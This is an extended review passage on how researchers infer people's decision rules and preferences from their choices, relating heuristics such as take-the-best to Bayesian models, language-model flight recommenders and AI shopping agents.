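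Even a record of each person's choices can't show which rule they used if the rules predict the same choices. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, raised this problem about a one-reason rule for choosing between gambles. Other information often favored the same gamble the rule predicted, so people's choices couldn't show whether they had used only one reason.

Take-the-best, the rule of deciding by the most valid fact that separates two options, can give the same answer as a full calculation on nearly every choice. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks (2003) asked people which of two companies' shares would do better, given four yes-or-no facts about each company. The facts pointed to the right company 80%, 75%, 70% and 69% of the time. The two methods gave different answers on only eight of the 120 possible pairs of companies, so someone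 who always did the full calculation would still agree with take-the-best on the other 112.

### Fitting rules to one person's choices

To fit rules to a person, a researcher works out how probable the person's answers would be under each rule, allowing for some mistakes. Suppose people who use a rule name its flight 80% of the time and each of the other two flights 10% of the time. When the fixed price rule and the Bayesian Assistant pick different flights, a price-rule user is eight times as likely as a Bayesian to name the cheapest. If someone names the cheapest flight in four such rounds and the Bayesian Assistant's flight in a fifth, those answers multiply the odds in favour of the price rule by 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 ÷ 8, or 512.

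In the flight example, the cheapest-flight rule and the Bayesian Assistant disagree only in sets 2 and 3, if the sets are in order. If a person named the Bayesian Assistant's flight in set 2 and the cheapest in set 3, the odds between the two would not change, so two informative rounds are too few to classify anyone who isn't perfectly consistent.

The result also depends on which rules the researcher compares. Suppose a fact that is right 90% of the time favours company A, and two facts that are each right 60% of the time favour company B. Take-the-best picks A. Studies of this kind usually compare it with a sum weighted by validity, which picks B because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. But Bayes' rule also picks A if the facts are independent. The first fact favours A by 9 to 1 and the other two together favour B by 2.25 to 1, so A is ahead by 4 to 1. A researcher who compared only the two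 simpler methods would therefore classify someone who used Bayes' rule as a user of take-the-best.

In *When to use which heuristic*, Lieder and Griffiths had 120 people make 30 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. They chose the companies so that take-the-best and the weighted sum gave different answers every time. Each method was right in half of the decisions, so anyone who used only one of them would have scored 50%, but people scored 64.6%. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people switch methods to suit the problem, but they accept that people may have used a single, more complex method. An approximation to Bayes' rule could be one such method.

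Rieskamp (2008) warns more generally in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that nobody can observe a strategy directly, so saying that someone uses one is always an interpretation based on how well it fits their behaviour.

### Recording what people look up

Newell and Shanks observed how people choose more directly by hiding the facts about two companies and charging a penny to reveal each one. Someone who uses take-the-best should buy the most valid fact first and stop as soon as a fact separates the companies. Buying more would waste money, because it couldn't change that person's answer.

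Newell and Shanks ran three experiments, each with 60 practice decisions followed by 120 in which people had to pay. In the first, people had to learn from practice which facts were most useful. In the second, the researchers told them how the facts ranked in usefulness. In the third, they also removed chance from the outcomes, so that the company with the better facts always won.

| Experiment | Reward for a right answer | People | Decisions with unneeded purchases | People who bought in the right order and usually stopped in time |
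|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5p | 8 | 15% | 1 |
| 1 | 10p | 8 | 64% | 0 |
| 2 | 5p | 12 | 44% | 4 |
| 3 | 5p | 24 | 25% | 11 |

Two of the eight people in the first row's group bought nothing in most decisions and guessed, so the 15% in that row makes the group look closer to take-the-best than it was. Only one of the eight bought the facts in roughly the right order and never bought too many.

For the third experiment, Newell and Shanks report that "an impressive 75%" followed take-the-best. That figure covers only the 16 people who had learned the order of the facts and bought them in that order, and it includes someone who guessed in 86% of decisions. The 11 people in the table are 46% of all 24 participants.

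Take-the-best was by far the most profitable method in that experiment. Two people were each right 91.6% of the time, but the one who never bought an unneeded fact earned £3.47, while the one who bought all four every time earned 75p. Some people still preferred to pay for more evidence. After the second experiment, several had said that they didn't trust one fact on its own because a company with every fact in its favour sometimes lost.

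Newell and Shanks then showed the 24 people the eight pairs on which take-the-best fails, this time on paper with all the facts shown for free. When people had to pay for facts, they got an average of 1.5 of these pairs right, and 11 got all eight wrong, as take-the-best would. On paper, the average rose to almost 4, and two people got all eight wrong. The average of 4 is another figure that doesn't show which rule people used, because coin-tossing would produce it, and so would a group in which half used take-the-best and half combined the facts. But the fall from 11 people to two suggests that many had used a single fact because the others cost money.

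The flight task resembles the paper version. Participants saw every feature of every flight at no charge, and Newell and Shanks found the least one-feature choice under that condition.

### When people use one feature

Bröder found a similar effect of cost in earlier experiments with shares. About 65% of people made choices that fit take-the-best when facts were expensive, compared with about 15% when facts were cheap or free. The 65% may be partly due to the design, because people could buy the facts only in order of validity.

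In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review their own work. Across 11 experimental conditions, the more profitable take-the-best was compared with a weighted sum, the larger the share of people whose choices fitted it (a correlation of 0.83). In every condition, though, a sizeable minority used the less profitable method.

A result from Bröder and Schiffer counts against the idea that people use one feature to save mental effort. They had half of their participants count the nines in a stream of digits while choosing shares. Take-the-best had a slight advantage in earnings, and 60% of the people without the extra task used it. Only 26% of those who were counting did, and the rest of that group combined several facts. Bröder and Newell infer that combining facts is fairly easy and that the hard part is working out which method suits the task. When people had to recall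 the facts from memory, however, extra tasks made take-the-best more common.

Comparing flights may be harder than comparing these shares. Bröder and Newell limit their conclusion to tasks of about the size they studied, with up to three options and six facts, nearly all of them yes-or-no. Flight prices and durations take many values, and participants in the flight task also had to learn whether higher or lower values of each feature were preferred.

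Practice also affects which method people use. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people start with some preference for each method and then use a method more often when it works well. In their four studies, once people had enough feedback, the method that worked best in a given environment also best predicted their answers. Their first experiment gave people 168 decisions, according to Lieder and Griffiths, whereas the flight participants had five.

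A five-round experiment therefore mostly shows how people start out. Rieskamp estimated those starting points for 24 people from an earlier share experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks. A right answer earned 7p and each of six facts cost 1p, so buying all six left a profit of 1p, while guessing earned 3.5p on average. Rieskamp estimated that 14 people still leaned towards the weighted sum at first, and 10 towards take-the-best. Newell, Weston and Shanks classified 11 people as using take-the-best by the end and nine as weighing the evidence, while the other four seemed to guess.

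Bröder and Newell also report that people at first prefer to use all the information, and suggest that they feel safer that way until they learn what they can ignore. If the flight participants started out like this, few would have looked only at price in the early rounds. The share studies therefore give little support to the fixed price rule as a default. They don't rule it out, because people know far more about air fares than about fictional companies, and many could already have had the habit of looking only at price.

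### Searching for a better theory

Most of these studies test whether take-the-best or a weighted sum better fits a person's choices. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used a computer system called AutoCog to look for other possibilities. AutoCog uses language models to design an experiment for which two theories make different predictions, run it on people recruited online, and rewrite the theory that does worse. Participants chose between two products using expert ratings and were told how reliable each expert was.

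AutoCog started with take-the-best and a weighted sum. After ten experiments with 250 people, its best theory was a weighted sum in which each person raises the experts' reliabilities to some power before using them as weights. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a high power produces take-the-best. For example, if four experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a power of 5 gives the first a weight of 0.59 and the other three a total of 0.57, so the first always outweighs the rest. On this theory, people differ in how heavily they lean on the best feature, with no sharp line between weighing everything and using one feature. Bröder and Newell discuss a similar possibility, in which everyone collects evidence until they have enough, but some people want more than others.

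Jagadish and colleagues tested the theory on an older experiment with 24 pairs of products. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual proportions of people choosing an option. The error was 0.038 for the new theory, 0.054 for the ordinary weighted sum and 0.076 for take-the-best.

In a second search, the ratings were whole numbers rather than yes or no, which is closer to choosing flights. AutoCog's best theory was a weighted sum in which an extra point matters less when a rating is already high. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered their predictions and tested them on new participants. On pairs designed to distinguish this theory from take-the-best, people's choices matched the theory 27 percentage points more often than they matched take-the-best.

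In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), most of the same team ran AutoCog on a language model trained to imitate participants, then tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments from the second search. The best theory had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best. It describes people who look at the most reliable rating first and may decide on that rating alone if the options differ enough on it, but otherwise weigh all the ratings.

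These errors come from group proportions, so they show that take-the-best describes people in general poorly, but they don't rule out that some people use it. AutoCog may also miss one-feature rules. When Jagadish and colleagues gave it simulated people with known strategies, it recovered several of the strategies in five cycles, but needed up to 20 to get close to a rule that used a single cue.

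### Advising, inferring and teaching

Unlike the flight participants, people in these experiments did not have to work out what someone else wanted. People may simplify more when the decision is someone else's. Kray and Gonzalez compared advice with choice in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice* (1999). By Gonzalez's summary, advisers tend to focus on one prominent attribute while people choosing for themselves try to deal with the trade-offs, which would explain why someone else's decision often looks simpler than one's own.

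If flight participants treated the task as giving advice, they may have relied on one feature more than the share studies suggest. The task differed from giving advice, though, because participants saw the user's own choice after every round. An adviser says what would be good for someone, and the advice may never be shown to be wrong.

Evidence on how people infer others' tastes points away from one-feature rules. In Jern and colleagues' ranking experiment, participants' judgments agreed with a Bayesian model. But people differ here too. Some of Vélez and colleagues' participants combined the other person's choices with their own taste in films, and an average over all participants would have described only that group.

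Teaching also requires working out what is in someone else's mind. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025), some human participants reasoned about what the learner knew and others used a simple rule. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe the task and give it to language models in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*

The learner moves down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. A Bayesian teacher uses that path to infer which connections the learner probably doesn't know, and reveals the one expected to raise the learner's total most. A teacher with the simple rule picks the connection whose two ends have the highest rewards, without considering the learner. The researchers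 fitted both methods, along with several others, to each teacher's choices. Human scores fell into two clusters, high for people who reasoned about the learner and low for those who used simple rules. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the task, also found that the most effective teachers reasoned about what the learner knew.

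People who practised on networks where the simple rule happened to give the right answer relied on it more afterwards than people whose practice had exposed its faults. They also did worse on networks where the rule was misleading. If the sets are in order, the user in the flight example gave people a similar experience by taking the cheapest flight twice before turning it down.

People also taught better when they were prompted to think about the learner by first marking three connections the learner might not know. The improvement lasted after the marking stopped. If the flight questionnaire worked in the same way, people would rely on price more in an ordinary setting than in the experiment.

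The Bayesian teacher model best described most of the language models, though several, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were as mixed in their strategies as people. Marking connections didn't reliably improve the models' teaching, and sometimes made it worse. So people and language models can differ in their use of simple rules even when the language models haven't been fine-tuned on a Bayesian program.

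### A test for the flight task

A new flight experiment could borrow from all these methods to test the views against each other. It would need choice sets in which price favors one flight and the preferences the user has already revealed favor another. These sets are easiest to build if the flights in each have the same duration and number of stops, so that only departure time and price matter.

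Suppose the first set offers a flight at 6:00 AM for $370, one at 2:00 PM for $640 and one at 10:00 PM for $280, and the user takes the 6:00 AM flight. Of the 624 profiles, 225 favour that flight over both of the others, and all 225 include a preference for leaving early. (Another 24 profiles ignore both features and would choose at random.) Participants then see one of two second sets:

| Second set | Earliest flight | Middle flight | Cheapest flight |
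|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 6:00 AM, $550 | 2:00 PM, $730 | 10:00 PM, $280 |
| Narrow gap | 6:00 AM, $820 | 2:00 PM, $730 | 7:36 AM, $280 |

Each way of predicting leads to a different pair of answers, except that the best-record rule and Bayesian inference with equal priors agree:

| Way of predicting | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price rule | Cheapest | Cheapest |
| Best-record rule | Earliest | Earliest |
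| Bayes' rule, all profiles equally likely | Earliest (225 of 225) | Earliest (125 of 225) |
| Bayes' rule, nobody prefers high fares | Earliest (150 of 150) | Cheapest (100 of 150) |

When the gap in departure times is wide, only people who follow the fixed price rule, or whose prior about price is much stronger than those in the table, name the cheapest flight. When the gap is narrow, the ordinary belief that nobody likes paying more is enough to make the cheapest flight the better guess. People who change their answer between the two sets are taking account of how much earlier the flight leaves, which neither simple rule does.

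The experiment should also vary what participants know about the users. Researchers could tell one group that tastes are random, so that as many users like high fares as low ones, and another that users resemble ordinary travellers and never prefer high fares. Both descriptions should be true of the users each group sees. A Bayesian in the first group should name the earliest flight in the narrow-gap set, and a Bayesian in the second should name the cheapest. Someone who follows either simple rule would give the same answer in both groups. This comparison would also distinguish the best-record rule from Bayesian inference with equal priors. The description might not change the answer of a Bayesian who misunderstood or disbelieved it, so participants should say beforehand how common they expect each kind of traveller to be.

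Finally, the experiment needs more than five rounds. A user who keeps turning down the cheapest flight should eventually change the mind of anyone with a prior, but how soon depends on the strength of the prior and on how erratic the assistant thinks users are. Suppose an assistant considers only two kinds of user, those who care only about price and those who care only about leaving early, and sees the user take the earliest flight every time. The assistant also believes that users sometimes take one of the other two flights by mistake, with equal probability. The table gives the number of such choices after which the assistant stops naming the cheapest flight:

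| Prior that only price matters | Users err 10% of the time | Users err 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 7 |

People have seen at most four choices when they make their fifth recommendation, so the original experiment could not have distinguished the two strongest priors in the right-hand column from the fixed price rule. Ten or twelve rounds would be enough for every case in the table.

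The researchers could then fit each method to each participant, estimating that person's prior and error rate at the same time. Before recruiting anyone, they should simulate participants who use each method and check that the fitting identifies the method correctly. Some people might still name the cheapest flight after ten refusals, which either the fixed price rule or a sufficiently extreme prior could explain. But if the same people also ignored the description of the users, the prior would predict nothing that the rule doesn't.

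## Which users accuracy should be measured on

The accuracy figures for the flight task, such as 37% for the original Gemma and 81% for the Bayesian Assistant, are averages over all 624 simulated users, so a traveller who wants long, expensive flights counts as much as one who wants short, cheap ones. An assistant that assumes people like low fares will often be wrong about travellers who want expensive flights. Because real travellers far more often want short, cheap flights, the same assumption can do poorly in the study but well at a travel agency.

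### What a default guess can score

A default guess, such as the fixed price rule produces, is a recommendation that an assistant makes to every user, whatever the user chose before. Over the study's whole population, a default guess can be right at most half the time, because every simulated user has a mirror image whose weights have the opposite signs. The flight that one of them likes most is the flight that the other likes least, so the guess can be right for at most one of the two.

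Of the 624 profiles, 80 describe travellers we call ordinary, who never prefer late departures, long flights, extra stops or high fares. Another 80 have the opposite tastes, and the other 464 mix the two. The table compares two default guesses on the three choice sets from the earlier example. One is the cheapest flight. The other, the balanced guess, is the best flight for someone who cares equally about an early departure, a short flight, few stops and a low fare. Each entry is the number of users, out of 80, for whom the guess is right.

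| Guess | Users | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight | Ordinary | 78 | 50 | 9 | 57% |
| Cheapest flight | Mirror images | 0 | 6 | 32 | 16% |
| Balanced guess | Ordinary | 78 | 50 | 59 | 78% |
| Balanced guess | Mirror images | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5% |

Counting ties as wrong, both guesses do far better with ordinary travellers than with their mirror images. But the cheapest flight is the worse of the two for ordinary travellers, because people who like low fares usually like other things too. In set 3, the cheapest flight leaves at 10:00 PM, and only nine of the 80 would take it. So an assistant that served only ordinary travellers would still have a reason to avoid the fixed price rule.

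### Five hundred people as users

Qiu and colleagues also ran the experiment with real people as the users. They recruited 500 participants through Prolific. Each participant rated their own preferences on the four features, then chose one of three flights in each of five choice sets. The instructions asked participants to stick to their stated preferences, and they had to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing. There were 50 different lists of five choice sets, and ten people saw each list. The researchers added three shuffled copies of each person's rounds so that no choice set always came last, when people might be paying less attention. The models and the Bayesian Assistant then tried to predict the choices.

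Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights. The original models, which had done badly with simulated users, predicted real people's choices well from the start. But they didn't improve as they saw more choices, so they seem to have succeeded by predicting what most people like.

To test this explanation, Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose profiles matched the preferences that participants had stated. The original Gemma was right about 60% of the time for these users, compared with 37% for all 624. Simulated users always follow their preferences, so the higher accuracy must come from which preferences they have.

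The two percentages also imply that Gemma may have done worse than guessing for the users left out. If each profile counts once and the filter kept 200 profiles, Gemma was right only about 26% of the time for the other 424. The researchers don't report how many profiles they kept, but if it was more than about 90, accuracy for the rest falls below the one-third expected from guessing. A default that suits most people can therefore serve an unusual user worse than no default.

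With real people, the fine-tuned models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching consistently beat oracle teaching. Its advantage over the original models was less consistent. Bayesian teaching doubled Gemma's accuracy with simulated users, but with real people Qiu and colleagues say only that Bayesian-taught models beat the original ones in "at least some" model families.

One reason is that the original Gemma had less room to improve with real people. Its accuracy was already around 60%, and the ratings people gave to describe themselves predicted only 60% of their choices.

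The researchers removed this limit by testing Gemma on 100 new choice sets and calculating the right answers from each person's stated preferences. The original Gemma was the most accurate version before seeing any choices, but its accuracy fell as it saw more, while the Bayesian-taught version improved and ended up ahead.

### The defeat of the exact Bayesian Assistant

Qiu and colleagues report that the Bayesian-taught models also predicted real people's choices better than the exact Bayesian Assistant did. They take this as a sign that language models handle inconsistent choices better than a fully specified program does.

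The Bayesian Assistant's equal priors and strict likelihood suited the simulated users but not these people, so this result doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian model that starts with a prior estimated from other participants' ratings and allows for occasional mistakes. The study doesn't include one, so we don't know whether the trained models would be more accurate.

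The participants weren't a sample of real customers either. They were paid to choose between imaginary flights, and the random choice sets included trips no airline would sell. But their stated preferences are surely closer to those of real travellers than those of a population in which half of the people with a view about price want to pay more.

### Right on average and wrong for the unusual user

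The experiment supports arguments for and against the default. Defenders can argue that it is accurate for most people and needs no evidence, so it helps most in the first round, when a learner can only guess. But critics can object that an assistant that never moves beyond the default has learned nothing about its user. It will give a traveller who keeps choosing expensive direct flights the same advice on the fifth trip as on the first.

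Qiu and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops for unusual users. For each version of Gemma, they calculated the distance between a user's profile and the average of the model's stated expectations about users' preferences. They then fitted a straight line relating this distance, which ranged from 0 to about 2, to the model's final-round accuracy.

| Assistant | Change in accuracy per unit of distance (percentage points) |
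|---|---|
| Original Gemma | −10.46 |
| Gemma after oracle teaching | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Gemma after Bayesian teaching | 1.48 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 1.01 |

The original Gemma lost about ten points for each unit of distance, and Bayesian teaching removed this loss. In one example, the user's preferences were far from what Gemma expected, and both Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant started badly. The Bayesian Assistant got close to the true profile after a few rounds, but the original Gemma kept giving high probabilities to profiles that the user's choices had already contradicted.

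This regression is weaker evidence about price than it looks. Before seeing any choices, Gemma gave a clear expectation about only one feature, the number of stops, so a user's distance from that expectation depends more on their feelings about stops than about fares. The penalty shows that Gemma did worse with users whose preferences it didn't expect, but those users didn't necessarily like high fares.

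We can roughly estimate how many unusual users it takes to make a default less accurate than inference by supposing that every user is either an ordinary traveller or a mirror image. In the three example sets, the balanced guess was right for 78% of the first group and 5% of the second. The Bayesian-taught Gemma was right 57% of the time after one choice and 76% after five, and its accuracy hardly depended on the kind of user. The balanced guess would therefore be more accurate after one choice if more than about 71% of users were ordinary, and after five choices if more than 97% were. Other choice sets would give other percentages, but the share of ordinary users required should always rise as evidence accumulates.

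An assistant can do both by using the default as a prior and then learning. One method in *Agentic-Priors* does this with a prior taken from a language model. One prompt describes a man aged 39 to 54 who earns over 100,000 Swiss francs, travels first class on business and shares the fare with his employer. The model has to estimate how many francs he would pay to save an hour, without any record of his past choices. A default made this way can differ between travellers, so a business traveller needn't start with the same assumed tastes as a student.

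### Do untrained models assume that everyone wants the cheapest option?

A model's default makes a good prior only if it describes real people well. In their blog post for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen remark that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which suggests a crude default.

Qiu and colleagues report such a habit only in people and don't say how often any original model recommended the cheapest flight.

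The best evidence in the study is two models' priors, the probabilities they gave to a user's possible preferences before any interaction. The researchers read off the probability Gemma 2 9B gave to each rating from 1 to 5, and prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to state its probabilities. Gemini's prior favoured short and early flights as well as cheap ones, so it was closer to the balanced guess than to the fixed price rule. Gemma's prior put most of its probability on the user having no preference about price.

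However, Gemma's statements may be a poor guide to its behaviour. A model with almost no expectations should not have done so well with real people before learning anything about them, so its recommendations must have favoured the kinds of flight that people tend to like.

A study of hotel bookings also suggests that Gemma gives price more weight than its stated prior implies. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, with no information about what the customer wanted. It used each model's choices to estimate how much extra the model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale when a room costs about $250. The estimate for Gemma 2 9B was $68, the lowest of the 20 models with reliable estimates. Gemma was also among the eight most price-sensitive models.

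Gemma still wasn't following the fixed price rule, since it would pay something for better reviews. The amount also depended on the prompt, rising from $70 to $215 when Kireyev added a brief description of a client. We therefore can't apply the hotel result directly to the flight task, where the model is told that the user has specific preferences.

### What shopping agents do about price

Other recent studies examine language models as shopping agents, which choose products for a customer. These studies test the blog post's claim more directly than the flight study does, because they vary prices and record what the agent buys.

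Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online shop. Thirteen significantly favoured the cheaper product, by 15 to 34 percentage points. Most responded more strongly to customer ratings, and o4 Mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81 points. When the two products had the same rating, the models often chose by price, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points.

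This pattern resembles the lexicographic heuristic, with ratings first and price as the tie-breaker. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents use such a hierarchy. They also found that price had only a modest effect on the choice even when one product cost twice as much, as we would expect if the agents responded mainly to which product was cheaper. Thirty people who made the same kinds of choice favoured the cheaper product by only 9 points, which could be due to chance. They never saw the version with equal ratings, so we can't say whether they would also have relied on price there.

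The agents readily gave up their defaults when the prompt described the customer. When it described a tight budget, for example, they chose almost entirely on price. But following a stated preference is easier than working one out from earlier choices.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues asked AI agents to choose what would suit "a typical person", which comes close to asking for the agents' prior about shoppers. They showed each agent eight products at a time and randomly varied the prices, ratings and positions. A 1% increase in a product's price reduced its chance of selection by about 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and by about 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers describe these responses as broadly similar to those of human shoppers.

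None of the three agents simply bought the cheapest product. For GPT-4.1, a rating 0.1 stars higher was worth a price increase of 67%. When the saving was small, it failed about 9% of the time to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical items, which an agent with the fixed price rule would never do.

Kireyev found wide differences among models. On the same hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms that cost $393. Five small models made almost no use of the features and nearly always chose the first hotel listed. Some others were slightly less likely to choose the very cheapest rooms than ones that cost a little more, perhaps because they treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, points to a related difficulty in such experiments. Changing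 a price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about details the prompt leaves out.

If anything, the models in the hotel study gave price too little weight, which is the opposite of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The typical model would pay $269 for an extra review point, while earlier studies of human bookings estimated between $0 and about $61. Those studies measured different things, and nobody has given people the same hotel choices, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

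Flights in the recommendation task have no customer ratings, which were the agents' main reason for paying more in these studies. Price could therefore matter more in that task, as it did when Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating. Qiu and colleagues could settle the question by counting how often the original models recommended the cheapest flight, since they already have the recommendations.

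## What a system can learn from someone who picks the cheapest

Travellers, like assistants, can choose by price alone. Someone who books a cheaper ticket with a longer journey may never have looked at the duration. But if a system that learns from bookings assumes that travellers use a weighted sum, it will infer that this traveller compared the saving with the extra time and preferred the saving.

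### Choices that don't match stated preferences

Real people don't very closely follow a weighted sum based on their own ratings. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people act as users, turned each person's ratings into weights, and worked out which flight had the highest total. People chose that flight 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though the instructions asked them to follow their ratings. About 40% of people chose it in at least four of the five rounds. We would expect 34% if everyone had the same 60% chance each round, so some people were probably more consistent than others or had easier choices.

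Inattention could explain the 60% consistency if people picked at random in 60% of rounds and followed their ratings in the rest. That seems like a lot of random picking for people who had to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing.

People may instead have used a one-feature rule. If the ordinary travellers from the earlier comparison of default guesses had rated their preferences honestly and then bought the cheapest flight every time, their consistency in the three example sets would have been 57%. Three sets are too few to conclude much from how close this is to 60%, but people who never weigh features against each other could evidently produce a figure of this size.

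The ratings may also be inaccurate. Someone who gives the strongest rating to both low prices and short flights gets a weight of −1 for each, which makes an hour worth $46 on the study's scales. If this person would pay only $25 to save an hour, they will sometimes choose a slower, cheaper flight that contradicts their ratings, without making a mistake or taking a shortcut.

These explanations predict different mismatches. Inattentive people should take each of the two other flights about equally often. People who go by price should take the cheapest, and people who stated their preferences badly should mostly depart from their ratings when two flights have similar totals. Qiu and colleagues don't report which flights people took instead, but they have published their data, so it should be possible to check.

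### How a cheap ticket misleads a learner

Suppose a user has a weight of −1 on duration and −0.5 on price, so that an hour is worth about $92. The user chooses between the familiar flights C ($200, 8 hours) and D ($350, 3 hours), which leave at the same time and have the same number of stops. The totals are −0.44 for C and −0.27 for D, so D is better. But the user sorts the flights by price and picks C, saving $150 and losing five hours worth about $460.

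A learner with a strict likelihood, like the Bayesian Assistant, now rules out the user's true profile permanently, even if the user goes on to make a hundred careful choices of short flights.

A softmax likelihood, the kind that lets users make mistakes, avoids this. We multiply each total by a number called the sharpness before taking exponentials. At a sharpness of 0, the user picks at random, and as the sharpness grows, the softmax approaches the strict likelihood. We use 4, the value with which Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the language models' recommendations with the Bayesian Assistant's. The probability that a user with the true profile takes C is then:

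1 / (1 + e^(4 × 0.173)) = 1/3

Here 0.173 is the difference between the two totals. The true profile loses some probability but survives.

However, a user who goes by price will also take C the next time. Suppose the learner assumes that nobody likes long flights or high fares, so duration and price can each have a weight of 0, −0.5 or −1. Excluding the user who cares about neither leaves eight profiles, which the learner initially treats as equally likely. In two of them, only price matters.

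| Times the user has taken C | True profile | Only price matters | Flight with the best expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 25% | D |
| 1 | 9.2% | 34% | D |
| 2 | 6.3% | 44% | C |
| 5 | 1.5% | 68% | C |
| 10 | 0.1% | 89% | C |

After two choices, the learner would book the eight-hour flight. After ten, it assigns a probability close to 1 that the user doesn't mind how long a flight takes.

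Equal priors over all 624 profiles make the inference worse. Someone who likes long flights is even more likely to take C than someone who cares only about price. After five choices, the learner assigns an 84% probability to the user preferring long flights, although this user wants a short flight most.

Despite this misreading, the learner will keep predicting correctly that the user takes C from this pair of flights. It would count as a success in the flight study, which scores assistants only on predicting choices. The misreading does harm when the system starts booking flights itself. Given the second choice set from the earlier example, it might buy the $100 flight that takes 16 hours, although this user would much rather pay $370 for one that takes under four and a half.

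### Why allowing for mistakes is not enough

A softmax learner puts more and more weight on price because its model assumes that mistakes vary from one choice to the next. A user who weighed the features but sometimes slipped would choose C a third of the time and D the rest, and the choices of D would correct the wrong impression. A user who follows a rule makes the same "mistake" every time, so the learner never gets that correction.

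Lowering the sharpness only delays the problem. At a sharpness of 4, each choice of C roughly doubles the odds of a strong preference for price alone over the true profile. At a sharpness of 1, each choice raises those odds by about 19%, so 20 choices shift them as much as five do at a sharpness of 4. The learner also learns more slowly from users who do weigh the features.

The published tests of noisy users therefore don't help much here, because no user in them leaned consistently towards one feature. The Bayesian-taught Gemma beat the Bayesian Assistant with error-prone users, but those users picked their wrong flights at random. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise replaced some of a user's choices with random ones. One random choice didn't significantly change how often Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, but with three they agreed less often.

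In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Inferring the rule along with the preferences

Evans and colleagues address this by inferring a person's biases and preferences together. They built a small simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Their simulated people may discount the future in a way that makes a nearby donut hard to resist. A "naive" person sets off for the café, passes the donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" one expects this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

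In one test, the learner was shown a person eating donuts twice and reaching the café once, by the longer route. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because a detour around the donut shop makes little sense for someone who would rather have a donut. Evans and colleagues also showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. Neither figure is far above half, and they note that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

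We can try the same remedy on the flights. Suppose the learner initially gives a 50% probability to the user following a price rule, in which case the user takes C whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the user chooses by a weighted sum with a softmax. Here are the three learners after the user has taken C five times:

| Learner | True profile | Only price matters |
|---|---|---|
| Any of them, before the first choice | 12.5% | 25% |
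| Strict likelihood | 0% | 67% |
| Softmax | 1.5% | 68% |
| Softmax or price rule | 12.1% | 26% |

The third learner is now 97% sure that the user follows the price rule. It has learned almost nothing about what the user wants, because a price-rule user would have taken C whatever their preferences. It predicts that the user will take C, but if asked to book the better flight, it would choose D based on its prior. That choice is right for the user in the example but wrong for someone who truly cares only about price.

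The result of joint inference also depends on which ways of choosing the learner considers possible. If it assumes that people who use rules start with the feature that matters most to them, as in the lexicographic heuristic, it will take the price rule as evidence that price matters at least as much as duration, and will rule out the true profile as the strict learner did.

### What marketing researchers can recover

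Marketing researchers have estimated people's rules from data about products. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, found that two-thirds of their subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule to judge personal computers, but only one in five used the standard kind. So estimates of how common these rules are depend heavily on which variants a researcher includes.

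*Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) finds the rule that best fits a person's ranking of smartphones. The phones differed in seven features, such as price, brand and whether the phone flipped open, which the researchers split into 16 simple criteria, such as "costs $499". A person might use each criterion either to accept phones or to reject them, in any order, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules. The number of new errors a criterion causes depends on which criteria came before it, but not on their order. A computer can therefore build up the best rule by working through 65,536 subsets of criteria, which took under two seconds per person.

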